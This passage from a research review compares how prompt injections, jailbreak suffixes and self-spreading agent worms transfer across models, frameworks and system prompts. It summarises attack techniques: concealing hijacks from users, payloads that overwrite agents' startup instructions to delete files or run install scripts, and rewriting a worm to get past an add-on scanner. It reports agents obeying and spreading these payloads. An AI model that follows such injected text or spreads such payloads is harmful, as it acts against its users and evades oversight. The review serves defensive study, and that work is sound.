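
The two kinds of failure can have opposite causes. A model usually gets a science question wrong because it lacks knowledge or reasons badly, whereas a prompt injection works when the model can follow an instruction but fails to identify it as one to ignore. Models may therefore share a weakness in something they all do well, and a count of wrong answers can't measure that.

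## Do prompt injections transfer from one model to another?

Researchers have taken prompt injections that worked on one model and run them unchanged on others. Injections that work on the most resistant models usually work on other models too, but those that work on the least resistant models rarely work on the most resistant ones.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

The largest set of results comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). It ran on a platform operated by the security company Gray Swan, and its sponsors included AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models, whose names the organisers hid.

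Each of the 41 scenarios began partway through an ordinary task, such as sorting email, fixing a program or using a website. Participants wrote text to be inserted in one place that an outsider could plausibly control, such as an incoming email or a comment in a code file. To succeed, the text had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's reply to its user. About 3% of attempts succeeded, for a total of 8,648 successful attacks. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

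Real attackers would probably succeed less often than the participants, who could read the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for. The organisers had also asked companies to turn off their filters.

The concealment rule also exaggerates the gap between the models. Opus took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts and Gemini in about 16%, which is about an eightfold gap. It becomes seventeenfold when an attack counts only if the reply conceals it, because Opus more often revealed the attack. The eightfold gap is more relevant to a spreading payload, because an agent that forwards the payload has spread it even if it then tells its user.

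### Rerunning the attacks on every model

To measure transfer, the researchers took up to nine successful attacks for each combination of model and scenario, 2,679 in total. They ran each attack once on every model that could handle its scenario, including the model it had broken. They also added two targets that had not been in the competition, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 with its reasoning mode off.

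The 44 attacks that had broken Opus worked in 44% to 81% of tries on other models, depending on the model. Attacks that had broken Claude Sonnet 4.5, the next most resistant model, worked in 12% to 69% of tries. Those that had broken GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 worked in more than 10% of tries on every other model except Opus, where they worked in 1% to 5%.

Attacks on the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. The 276 attacks on Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, worked 25% to 64% of the time on other easily attacked models, but 1% of the time on Sonnet and 0% on Opus. At least 95 of them failed on every closed model.

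About 67 attacks, or 2.5% of the whole collection, worked on Opus. At least 22 of these had already worked on it in the competition, and at least about 18 were originally attacks on Sonnet, another Anthropic model. That leaves at most 27 that worked on Opus out of nearly 2,500 originally made against the other 11 models, or about 1%.

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that simpler tricks are enough against weaker models, but that getting past strong safety training requires exploiting a basic weakness in how models follow instructions. The asymmetry could also arise if all attacks worked the same way and differed only in strength, because an attack strong enough to beat the most resistant model would usually beat the rest. Strength can't be the whole explanation, though, because the tactics that worked best on the open models differed from those that worked best on Claude and GPT.

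The test probably inflates the transfer rates, partly because participants could adapt a text that had worked on one model and try it on the next. An attack recorded against one model may therefore have been developed on several. Nobody could adapt an attack to Gemini 3 Pro, so it gives a cleaner test. The collected attacks worked on it 16% of the time, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, although better training may account for some of that difference.

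The results for Opus are also the least certain. With only 44 attacks, chance could shift each percentage by up to 15 points. In the main rounds, attacks on Opus succeeded in only 13 of 37 scenarios, and any model may be easy to attack in those 13. A fairer comparison would use attacks on other models from the same 13 scenarios.

The collection also contains only successful attacks, so the transfer rates apply to texts that have already worked on at least one model. They are little help in estimating how often an attacker's first draft would work on any model.

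One family of attacks, 63 nearly identical texts by the same participant, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The texts give the agent a false account of its situation. Dziemian and colleagues see this as evidence of a weakness common to many models. The result shows that one idea can work across many scenarios and models with light editing, but not that any single text worked on all nine models. A payload that agents copy word for word isn't edited as it spreads, though its author could send out several versions at the start.

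### The same 630 injections on six web agents

Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, avoided the problem of adaptation by writing all their injections in advance. They paired each of 18 everyday tasks, set on copies of six websites including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn, with 35 injections, and ran the 630 combinations on six models. An injection succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link, which happened in 25% of runs.

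The injections that worked on GPT-5, the most resistant of the six, carried over to the other models 82.5% of the time on average. Those that worked on DeepSeek-R1, the least resistant, carried over 39.1% of the time. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop injections on the most robust agent and expect them to work on weaker ones.

Much of this asymmetry is simple arithmetic. GPT-5 fell for 80 injections and DeepSeek-R1 for 273, and 71 injections worked on both. Those 71 make up 89% of GPT-5's total but only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's. The published percentages allow the same calculation for the other models:

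| Second model | Injections that worked on it | Worked on both it and GPT-5 | Expected if independent | Carried over from GPT-5 | Carried over to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 59 | 13 | 74% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 72 | 16 | 90% | 56% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 65 | 22 | 81% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 63 | 24 | 79% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 71 | 35 | 89% | 26% |

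GPT-5 failed on 80 of the 630 injections and DeepSeek-R1 on 273. If those failures were independent, about 35 injections (80 × 273 / 630) would have worked on both. The actual overlap is twice as large, and for Claude and Llama it is more than four times the number expected by chance, so the models clearly share weaknesses. GPT-5 has fewer failures in total, so the shared failures are a larger fraction of them, and the transfer rate is higher from GPT-5 to DeepSeek-R1 than in the other direction.

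A model can fall for few prompt injections without having good defences. Llama 4 Maverick completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, so many injections may have failed on it because it could not use the websites properly. Even so, the injections that did work on it transferred to other models 70% of the time on average, not far below GPT-5's figure.

Part of the overlap comes from the form of the injections. Injections that used buttons caused 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures and 191 of DeepSeek-R1's 273. Assuming half the injections used buttons, the models' higher failure rate on them is enough to raise the expected number of shared failures from 35 to about 47. Eckhardt and Lee described the same effect of unequal difficulty for human programmers.

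Injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1 also worked on GPT-5 26% of the time, whereas attacks that worked on the weakest models in the competition almost never worked on Opus. One likely reason is that participants could stop as soon as a crude text worked on an easy model, while Korgul and colleagues did not tailor their injections to any model. GPT-5 may also have been easier to attack than Opus.

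### The dispute over universal suffixes

Researchers were arguing about transfer before they tested it on agents. The early work was on jailbreaks, in which the attacker is the user and wants the model to answer a request it should refuse. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), Zou, Wang and colleagues automatically searched for suffixes, strings of mostly meaningless characters that a user adds to the request. The search needs access to a model's internal calculations, so they ran it on small open models. It repeatedly replaced pieces of the suffix and kept the replacements that made the model more likely to start its answer by agreeing.

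The suffixes also worked on commercial models that were not used in the search. They succeeded on up to 84% of requests to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% of those to Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% of those to Claude. Zou and colleagues suggested that the GPT models may have been more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models in the search, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) replied in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*. They repeated the search and tried the suffixes on 13 open models, with inconsistent results. On Gemma-7B, Llama2-7B and one version of Starling-7B, all trained on preferences between answers, the suffixes did not increase harmful answers on average. Suffixes made for the smaller Llama 2 model failed on the larger one, and vice versa. The researchers reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

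Meade and colleagues said their results did not contradict the earlier ones. They objected to the claim that such suffixes transfer reliably to any model, but did not rule out that some transfer widely. They also used a stricter test of whether an answer was harmful, relying on a separate model to judge it, whereas the 2023 study matched strings of text.

For agents, the evidence now favours those who doubt that injections transfer between models. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) adapted the search to injections hidden in material that an agent reads. They ran it on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, then tried the successful injections on seven other models. Success rates were 22% to 36% on larger Qwen models, at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

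Like the specialised rice-blast fungus, these strings depend on quirks of their target, whether that is one model or a family of models. Injections in ordinary language may transfer better. Hofer and colleagues had GPT-5 write some, and these worked on Qwen3-4B about 45% of the time, nearly twice as often as the automatically found strings. The researchers did not rerun the GPT-5-written injections on other models. But the ones that worked on Qwen3-4B claimed authority to override the current task, and commands of that kind mostly failed on GPT-5. GPT-5 was more likely to follow injections that fitted in with its user's request.

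Jailbreaks can still transfer between model families. *JailBound* (2026) describes attacks developed on a Qwen model that succeeded 21% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44% on a Gemma model. A low transfer rate for one automatic method is therefore weak evidence that others transfer poorly.

### Estimating the transfer ratio

To turn a transfer rate into the transfer ratio t, one has to rerun the attack on its original model and divide its success rate on the second model by its success rate in the rerun. The rerun is needed because the attack may have succeeded the first time by luck.

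Dziemian and colleagues reran the attacks on their original models, but the text gives the success rates only as "at least 50%" for the Claude and GPT models and several others, including Qwen3 VL. This is enough to set limits on t. If all 44 attacks made for Opus worked on it again, t is 0.44 / 1, or 0.44, for the model on which those attacks worked least often. If only half of them worked again, t is 0.44 / 0.5, or 0.88. For the model on which they worked most often, t is between 0.81 and 1.62. A value above 1 means that the attacks work better on the second model than on the one they were made for, which is plausible when the first is the hardest to attack.

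Korgul and colleagues ran each injection only once on each model. Since no injection can succeed more than 100% of the time, their transfer rates are lower bounds on t. Hofer and colleagues measured success on both the original and the second model, so t can be calculated directly.

| Study | Attack made for | Tried on | Transfer ratio t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | every other model | at least 0.44 |
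| Dziemian and colleagues | GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.01 to 0.10 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Qwen3 VL 235B | other easily attacked models | at least 0.25 |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Qwen3 VL 235B | Claude Opus 4.5 | about 0.01 at most |
| Korgul and colleagues | GPT-5 | five other models | at least 0.74 |
| Korgul and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 | at least 0.26 |
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | larger Qwen models | 0.35 to 0.76 |
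| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | below 0.05 |

So t is high from strong models to weak ones and can be close to zero in the other direction. No single value of t describes a mixed population, because t depends on which model the attacker worked on. For a payload with an R of 2.4, the critical value of t is about 0.42, and even the lowest estimate for attacks made for Opus is slightly above that. For attacks made for Qwen3 VL, t would be far below the critical value on Opus but might exceed it on other easily attacked models.

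These ratios are for harmful actions and clicks. None of the three studies measured whether an agent would copy the attack into its next message, and t could be different for copying.

### Tests on newer models

Research since the competition includes models that were not available to its participants. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) tested whether injections hidden in images carry over to other models and to other prompts and images. In the results for GPT-5.5, the success rate fell from 47% to 20% in one test and 30% in the other, or about two-fifths and two-thirds of the original rate.

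*SEAL* (2026) describes two types of attack through the tools an agent uses. Both were developed on small open models, and one also worked on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. As in the competition, transfer was lopsided, even though all the models used to develop the attacks were small. Attacks made for Qwen models worked well on Llama models, which were generally easier to attack, but attacks made for Llama worked less well on Qwen. The success on GPT-5.5 is evidence against the claim that attacks on weak models never work on strong ones.

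An attacker may not need a single injection that works on every model. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a language model to write injections against one leading model, and this attacker model also succeeded against others it had not trained on, including GPT-6-Luna. Its ability to write injections carried over, so its users could produce a separate payload for each model in a mixed population. Where the attacker model did poorly at first, the paper proposes training it further on the new target.

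Attackers of this kind also make it harder to compare models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes a test with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, and advises caution in comparing models because Shade was trained against Claude models. A model from another company might look safer only because of this training.

### Why the same text works on different models

One explanation for transfer is that models represent text internally in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested this idea in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 open models and 10,329 jailbreak prompts. To measure similarity, they gave every model the same 10,000 harmless prompts and listed, for each prompt, the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. Two models counted as similar if their lists overlapped heavily. Jailbreaks always transferred well between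 highly similar models, but transfer between less similar models varied.

A correlation like this could have other causes, so Angell and colleagues also made models more alike. They trained a student model on a teacher model's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, in three pairs from different families. In one pair, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three, jailbreaks that worked on the student became more likely to work on the teacher, although the training data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests. This supports the suggestion about Vicuna and ChatGPT. It also means an attacker can make a better practice target for a closed model by training another model on its ordinary answers.

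However, similarity may not help a buyer choose between companies. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 models using a different measure of similarity and suffixes found automatically. The suffixes transferred much more between more similar models within a family (correlation 0.91), but somewhat less between more similar models from different families (correlation −0.34). Three other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

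Wertheizer and colleagues still think shared representations cause transfer, and they built a defence on that idea. They trained a model to represent harmful prompts differently from another model, which cut the success rate of transferred attacks on Mistral-7B from 36% to 1.1%. But the training also pushed the model directly towards refusing, and in most cases it weakened attacks made for the defended model. The training may therefore have made the model more resistant in general, in which case the drop is weak evidence about why attacks transfer.

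Another explanation applies more directly to prompt injection. Developers label each piece of text a model reads as coming from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) argues that models infer a text's source mostly from how it sounds rather than from its label. On this account, a command on a web page works because it sounds like something a user would write.

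To test this, they trained a simple classifier to identify the source of a text from a model's internal state. They trained it on identical passages with different labels, so it could learn only the effect of the label. They then gave the models text written by real users but labelled as tool output. In four open models, from OpenAI, Nvidia and Alibaba, the classifier still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that this was user text.

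The degree of confusion also predicted whether attacks would work. Ye and colleagues placed the same harmful command in 212 different framings and ran 1,000 attempts on an agent summarising web pages. The agent followed the command 2% of the time when it registered least as user text and 70% of the time when it registered most.

The study didn't test transfer, but it suggests how transfer could occur. If models from different developers all mistake user-like text for the user's own words, one well-written command could work on all of them, even if their training data differ greatly. To confirm this, researchers would need to check whether the framings that confuse one model most also confuse the others most.

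The same explanation predicts that some attacks will transfer less well. Ye and colleagues also wrote texts that imitated the target model's reasoning. Rewording them to remove the model's style, while keeping the argument, cut their success rate from 61% to 10%. Since models reason in different styles, an imitation of one should work less well on another. In the competition, fake reasoning had the highest success rate of the 27 tactics that Dziemian and colleagues identified. When they reran the successful attacks on all the models, however, it worked 27% of the time, while three other tactics worked about 30% of the time. The difference is small, and most of the rerun attacks came from less resistant models, so this is only weak support for the prediction.

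## Self-spreading prompts tested on different models and system prompts

The first self-spreading payloads for language models date from 2024. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes two of them. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi's worm travelled between email assistants that automatically store old messages and retrieve them when writing new ones. Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* passed directly from model to model in a group of connected agents. Newer experiments cover more models and, unlike the transfer studies, also measure whether an agent passes the payload on.

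### A team of coding agents

Papadopoulos and colleagues gave six agents a shared software project. The agents took tasks from a queue, wrote files, ran commands and sent each other private messages, and each kept notes in a memory file. One agent had the payload in its system prompt and could only send messages.

The payloads were ideologies combined with a drive to spread them. Two were mostly harmless (concern for whales and for the welfare of AI systems) and two were harmful (the supremacy of AI over humans and the global dominance of one country). To find versions that spread well, the researchers had the model Kimi K2.5 rewrite a pool of candidates, usually over nine generations, and kept the most successful ones from each generation.

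At the end of a run, each agent received the text of its session so far, a warning that it was about to lose its context, and one last turn to write to its memory file. A judge model scored the file from 0 to 3, and an agent counted as compromised only if its file scored 3, meaning the notes clearly advocated the ideology. An agent that just played along in conversation did not count. The test could miss compromised agents. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 seemed to resist the AI-welfare payload mainly because it never wrote to its memory file.

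The AI supremacy ideology spread among copies of DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among copies of GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. The harmless ideologies spread on every model, apart from the DeepSeek case.

Much of this spread came directly from the first agent. When the researchers let it write to only one teammate, and let that teammate write to the rest, the payloads seldom spread beyond that teammate. The share of a team that adopted an ideology is therefore a poor guide to R, which depends on whether later agents pass the payload on.

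### A chain of brief meetings

The second experiment in the same paper measures what later agents do. Two agents meet, exchange messages for up to ten turns each, and then lose their context, so only their files carry over to the next meeting. One of each agent's files holds its personality and standing instructions. The software loads this file into the system prompt every time the agent starts, and the agent can edit it.

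The first agent starts with the payload in this file and meets several fresh agents. A judge model then checks whether each fresh agent's files contain the payload and instructions likely to make the agent spread it. Agents whose files contain both meet the next group. The researchers kept the number of meetings per step constant because a successful payload would otherwise have required exponentially more meetings.

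In this setting they also tested payloads meant to make a model create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly alter a programming tool, delete a user's files, or run an install script from an unknown source. They developed these payloads against Claude Haiku 4.5, the harder of their two main targets, and then tried them on other models.

The payloads usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash too, and GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune. Even when a Sonnet agent started with the payload in its own instructions, it deleted the text and warned the agent it met. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly. For copying, the transfer ratio from Haiku was therefore close to 1 for GPT-5.4, which comes from a rival company, and zero for Sonnet, which comes from Haiku's own developer. A buyer who paired Haiku with GPT-5.4 instead of Sonnet, in order to use different companies,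 would have had less protection.

Capability did not reliably predict resistance either. Newer and stronger models tended to resist, but GPT-5.4 did not. Resistance also varied by payload. GPT-5.4 and Haiku both rejected the AI supremacy payload in the coding team but spread the action payloads in the chain.

The first agent compromised 61% of the agents it met. Later agents that had stored the payload in their instruction file compromised 55%, while those that had stored it in an ordinary file compromised 17%, mostly because they never mentioned it at their next meeting. About 88% of the later attempts came from agents that had used the instruction file, so the average success rate for later attempts was about 50%. At that rate, a compromised agent would need to meet only two others for R to reach 1.

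Ideologies often changed as agents retold them in their own words, and some payloads kept spreading after losing most of their original message. The search tended to produce payloads that made agents copy the text word for word, which kept both the content and the infection rate stable over many meetings. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect that an ideology would be harder to preserve in a more varied pool of agents. They did not test this, and it applies less to a payload that agents copy exactly.

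The successful payloads also used similar language about resonance, nodes, memory and survival, whatever their content. Most of this language came from the model that wrote them, but nearly all the other models the researchers tried produced similar language when asked for such payloads. Removing it usually made the payloads less successful, especially the harmful ones. Models from different developers may therefore share associations that help a payload spread, though the experiments don't show that this is why one payload works on several models.

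### What the system prompt says

Papadopoulos and colleagues also changed the instructions given to the agents that the payload was meant to reach. Adding a short warning paragraph to the end of the usual instructions had by far the largest effect. It explained that some ideas try to spread themselves through agents, and told the agent to refuse any request to do something and pass it on. With this warning in place, none of the action payloads spread.

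They then searched for payloads that could get around the warning. They tested more than 150 candidates over 15 generations, all on Haiku, and none spread beyond one further agent. According to the researchers, this is because every payload they could make work depended on an explicit request to pass it on, which is what the warning describes. A cleverer attack might avoid such a request or get the model to ignore its system prompt.

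Warned agents often persuaded the compromised agent to remove the payload from its files, which protected the population more than immunity alone would. Herd protection would not require warning every agent, but the warning is only one paragraph long, so there is little reason not to give it to all of them.

Varying the target agents' system prompts with invented personalities did not protect them, and the payloads still spread. Each agent received one of five personalities at random, including a pirate and a Zen master. One agent, replying in pirate dialect, accepted a payload, stored it and promised to pass it on.

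Agents with nearly empty system prompts were more susceptible than those with the usual ones. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro began to succumb, though Sonnet did not. Giving agents a programming task reduced spread, mainly because compromised agents worked on the project and failed to pass the payload on. Telling agents that they were talking to strangers on an agent network made them more suspicious and also reduced spread.

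The system prompt's content therefore mattered more than whether prompts differed. The personalities changed an agent's tone and interests but included no rule about messages from other agents. They also didn't change the prompt's structure, so the result doesn't apply to defences that randomise a prompt's format.

A second study found protective instructions much less effective. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a worm on agents running in OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework that connects a model to its files, tools and messages. It tested three sets of safety rules from the OpenClaw community. General advice to be careful lowered the attack success rate from 65% to 55%, and a rule to treat outside content as data rather than instructions lowered it to 53%. The strictest set, which also told agents never to change their own instruction files at the request of a message,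 web page or add-on, lowered it to 37%. Each figure for the rules comes from 60 trials, so the difference between 55% and 53% means little.

Zhang and colleagues found that, in the failures, the model often read the safety rule and the payload in the same file, gave them equal authority and followed the one with more concrete steps. The successful warning in the other study mentioned the request to spread, while these rules mentioned files and sources. The models, payloads and delivery methods also differed, so it is unclear which difference made the warning work so much better.

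Together, the two studies still suggest that an organisation that writes its own system prompts could start by testing a specific warning on the model it already uses, and that giving each agent a different character is no substitute for such a warning.

### The same worm on five models

*AgentWorm* also has the clearest comparison between models, because Zhang and colleagues used the same fixed message templates on all five. The payload reaches an agent through a web page, an add-on from a community marketplace, or a direct message. It makes the agent copy the payload into its own startup instructions, carry out a harmful command the next time it starts, and send the payload to agents it meets afterwards. Zhang and colleagues ran 450 trials on each model.

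| Model | Stored the payload | Ran the harmful command | Passed the payload on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% |

Zhang and colleagues estimate R by assuming that each compromised agent meets five others and multiplying that number by the success rate in the last column. This gives 4.2 for MiniMax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. But an agent can spread the payload without running the harmful command, so the rate in the column for passing it on is the better measure. With that rate, R is 4.75 for MiniMax and 2.75 for Kimi.

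An even mix of all five models would have an R of about 3.7, if the rates stay the same when sender and recipient run different models. That is roughly a quarter lower than MiniMax alone but still far above 1. If we treat MiniMax as the model the worm was made for, the lowest transfer ratio is 0.58, to Kimi. This is well above the critical value of 0.21 for an R of 4.75, so adding more models that behave like these would not stop the worm.

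The models differed more on attacks by direct message than on attacks through the add-on marketplace. By direct message, the success rate ranged from 31% on Kimi to 96% on MiniMax. Through the marketplace, it was between 87% and 91% on four of the five models and 53% on Kimi. Agents normally follow an add-on's setup instructions, and models from four developers did so about equally often, so mixing those four would have given almost no protection against this route.

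Repeated readings of a payload helped the attacker in these trials, but by less than the final-size equation implies. Each compromised agent could try up to three times. Kimi's success rate rose from 22% on the first attempt to 40% within three, and GLM-5's rose from 48% to 56%. If the attempts were independent, the rates would have reached 53% and 86%. Part of the shortfall arises because these averages combine nine pairings of route and harmful command, some of which were much harder than others.

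When the researchers restricted which commands an agent could run, none of the harmful ones succeeded, but the payload spread almost as much as before. Agents still stored it in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%. Confining each agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment whose contents disappear after the session, kept the payload out of the startup file and reduced spread to zero on all four models tested. None of the 82 readable configuration files the team found on the code-sharing site GitHub turned sandboxing on.

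### Different frameworks

Agents can also differ in the software around the model. Zhang and colleagues tried to move their worm from OpenClaw to Hermes Agent, an independently developed framework, with the same model. The original version did not work. Hermes scans add-ons during installation, and the scanner blocked all three harmful commands every time. Hermes also loads the full text of an add-on only when the agent needs it, so the worm was not guaranteed to run at startup.

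After the researchers rewrote the worm to get past these obstacles, it succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% through the same kind of route on OpenClaw. A worm that copied itself unchanged would not have spread from one framework to the other, but an attacker who prepared two versions could have infected both. In this case, a second framework gave more protection against an unmodified worm than a second model did.

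That protection may not be reliable. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) reports a payload that spread over three hops between agents on different frameworks without being adapted to each one. Zha and Wang had optimised their payloads to survive summarising and paraphrasing, which agents do constantly when passing on information. They also report that the attack works on all the models they tested. They withhold the payloads and the frameworks' names while the developers prepare fixes, so the result shows that a worm can cross between frameworks, but not how often one would.

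Zha and Wang compared payloads in two places that the software loads into the model's context, and found that agents obeyed them more often in a user's message than in the system prompt. The chain experiment, where payloads in the system prompt spread best, doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the ordinary files in that experiment reached the model only if the agent chose to open them.

### Assistants that share only files

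A payload can spread between agents that never communicate directly. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, each person has a private assistant with its own memory. The assistants only read and write documents for their users, who share them as people do at work. An assistant that reads a poisoned document stores the payload in its memory and later puts it into a new document, which another user's assistant reads.

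In the main version of the attack, a compromised assistant sends each new document to a server that the attacker controls, and the server returns it with a fresh copy of the full payload. The assistant only has to retain the attacker's goal and the instruction to use the server.

The researchers tested four models in 36 simulated groups of 3 to 12 people, and then in three groups of 30. Early R is the number of assistants compromised by each assistant that was itself compromised in the first 15 time steps. Simulations ran for up to 60 time steps.

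| Model | Adopted the goal after reading a poisoned document | Assistants reached, small groups | Assistants reached, groups of 30 | Early R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 38% | 60–80% | 1.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 47% | 77–97% | 2.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 85% | 90–100% | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 90–100% | 1.6 |

Each model's R is based on three runs and between 19 and 30 early cases. Kimi's R is the highest only because one assistant compromised 19 others. Without that assistant, the average would be about 1.4. DeepSeek's R is modest even though every exposure succeeded, because an assistant can compromise only the assistants that happen to read its documents.

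The models that were most easily compromised also passed the payload on most often. After being compromised, GPT-OSS and DeepSeek put the attacker's goal into 83% to 86% of the documents they wrote, and Luna and Kimi into about half as many. Luna and DeepSeek differ by a factor of less than 1.5 in their chance of adopting the goal, but by a factor of almost 3 when that chance is multiplied by the chance of passing it on. Replacing the most susceptible model in a mixed population could therefore lower R by more than expected from its adoption rate alone.

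A mix of models also has the best chance of stopping the spread when R is this low. R averaged 1.66 over all four models. With two equally common models, it would fall below 1 if the transfer ratio were under about 0.2, and with three, if the ratio were under about 0.4. But the experiment did not measure a transfer ratio, because every group ran a single model and the researchers optimised a separate payload for each one. The search for a working payload took far longer for some models than for others.

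None of the worm experiments described here compares how the same payload spreads through a uniform population and a mixed one on the same network. Such a test would show whether R falls as predicted when agents on different models exchange the payload. Until someone runs one, the effect of mixing models has to be calculated from single-model results.

Several companies host DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the same payload behaved inconsistently depending on which company ran the model, so even a population that nominally runs one model may vary somewhat. The researchers kept searching across several hosts until they found a payload that worked more consistently on all of them. An attacker could use the same procedure against a mix of models, although differences between models are presumably larger than differences between hosts.

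The attacker's server is another threat to a mixed population. It inserts a new copy of the payload at every step, and nothing in the design limits it to a single text, so it could insert versions written for several models. Without the server, the attack was much weaker on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the only model tested this way. A poisoned document compromised 21% of assistants, and the payload reached a second assistant in 30% of runs. The payload was lost mostly because assistants left it out of their documents, rather than because they reworded it.

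Old documents can also restart an outbreak. In one DeepSeek run, a single document compromised 14 assistants directly over 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 cases in the group. An assistant on a resistant model would not pass the payload on, but the poisoned document would remain and could compromise a more vulnerable assistant if its user opened the document later.

### A mixed group that seemed to amplify a preference

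One experiment appears to show that mixing models makes spread worse. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) studied how preferences spread among three agents that judge each other's work. Each agent chose among five ways of answering, such as reasoning step by step or citing evidence. Another agent compared two of its answers and picked the better one, which made the first agent more likely to use that approach in the next round. After 20 rounds, Liu measured how far this feedback had shifted the first agent's preferences.

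In a chain of three copies of DeepSeek-chat with different evaluation prompts, the preference almost disappeared. The product of the three link strengths was about 0.013. A group of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-chat and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.296 on a measure of the whole network. Liu treats values clearly above 1 as amplification.

But these two results differ in network shape and measure, as well as in the models. In like-for-like comparisons, the mixed group spread preferences slightly less. On the whole-network measure, three copies of DeepSeek-chat scored 1.391, higher than the mixed group. For a chain, Liu gives every link in only one mixed run. Multiplying three links around a loop in that run gives about 0.003, compared with 0.013 for the single-model chain.

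Even this small advantage may be noise. The network measure counts each agent's influence on itself as 1, so it exceeds 1 whenever the agents influence each other at all, as Liu acknowledges. When Liu replaced the evaluating models with coin flips, preferences shifted by amounts statistically indistinguishable from those measured with the models.

Liu also gave the three different models the same neutral evaluation prompt, and the score rose from 1.299 with differing prompts to 1.498. Varied prompts may therefore weaken a tendency the models share, but the neutral-prompt result comes from a single run.

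Better measurements of this kind would still reveal little about exploits. Agents' preferences between approaches they all already use shift gradually over many rounds of feedback, whereas a payload can take over an agent in one reading, depending on whether the model obeys an instruction from the wrong source.

### What has appeared outside experiments

According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a September 2026 OpenAI note describes other injections that copied themselves into files and into Slack messages that travelled several hops. Like the email example, these appeared only in simulation.

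People have tried to start such outbreaks on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that had tens of thousands of active members at its peak. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites Riegler and Gautam, who counted 506 posts within 72 hours that contained prompt injections aimed at AI readers. The count shows that attempts were common, but not that any agent obeyed the injections or passed them on.

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for actual spread of such prompts in a collection of 1.4 million Moltbook posts up to March 2026. They removed a large spam campaign and searched the remaining 700,000 posts for language typical of self-spreading payloads. A model then checked the roughly 35,000 matches and identified about 2,000 posts, by about 400 authors, as attempts to spread something. The researchers then searched for other posts with the same links, phrases or meaning as those attempts.

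In nearly every case, one account or a handful of accounts wrote most of the posts. The most prominent campaign asked agents to post in a particular forum and repeat the request in their future posts. Seven accounts posting at the same regular intervals produced most of the traffic. Some other agents complied, but activity soon faded when the seven stopped, so the payload had apparently spread no more than one hop.

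A mock religion for agents came closest to spreading by itself. Other agents kept posting about it for a while after its main promoter slowed down. But it was also popular among people online, so some of those agents may have been following their owners' interests. Its installation command replaced an agent's instruction file, but agents other than the promoters made fewer than ten posts containing that command.

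The researchers also built a local imitation of Moltbook to see whether their own payloads could spread through public posts. The method that had worked in private meetings failed there. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, unrelated posts distracted them, and those that reposted a payload weakened it too much for it to spread further. The researchers had moderate success on Gemini 3 Flash only after they added an ordinary computer virus, an install script that overwrote the agent's instruction file directly, so the model no longer had to copy the payload itself.

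## Varying the filters and randomising the prompts

An organisation that runs all its agents on one model can still use different filters across deployments, or give each deployment its own prompt format so that a payload written for one does not fit the others.

### Filters in a row and filters side by side

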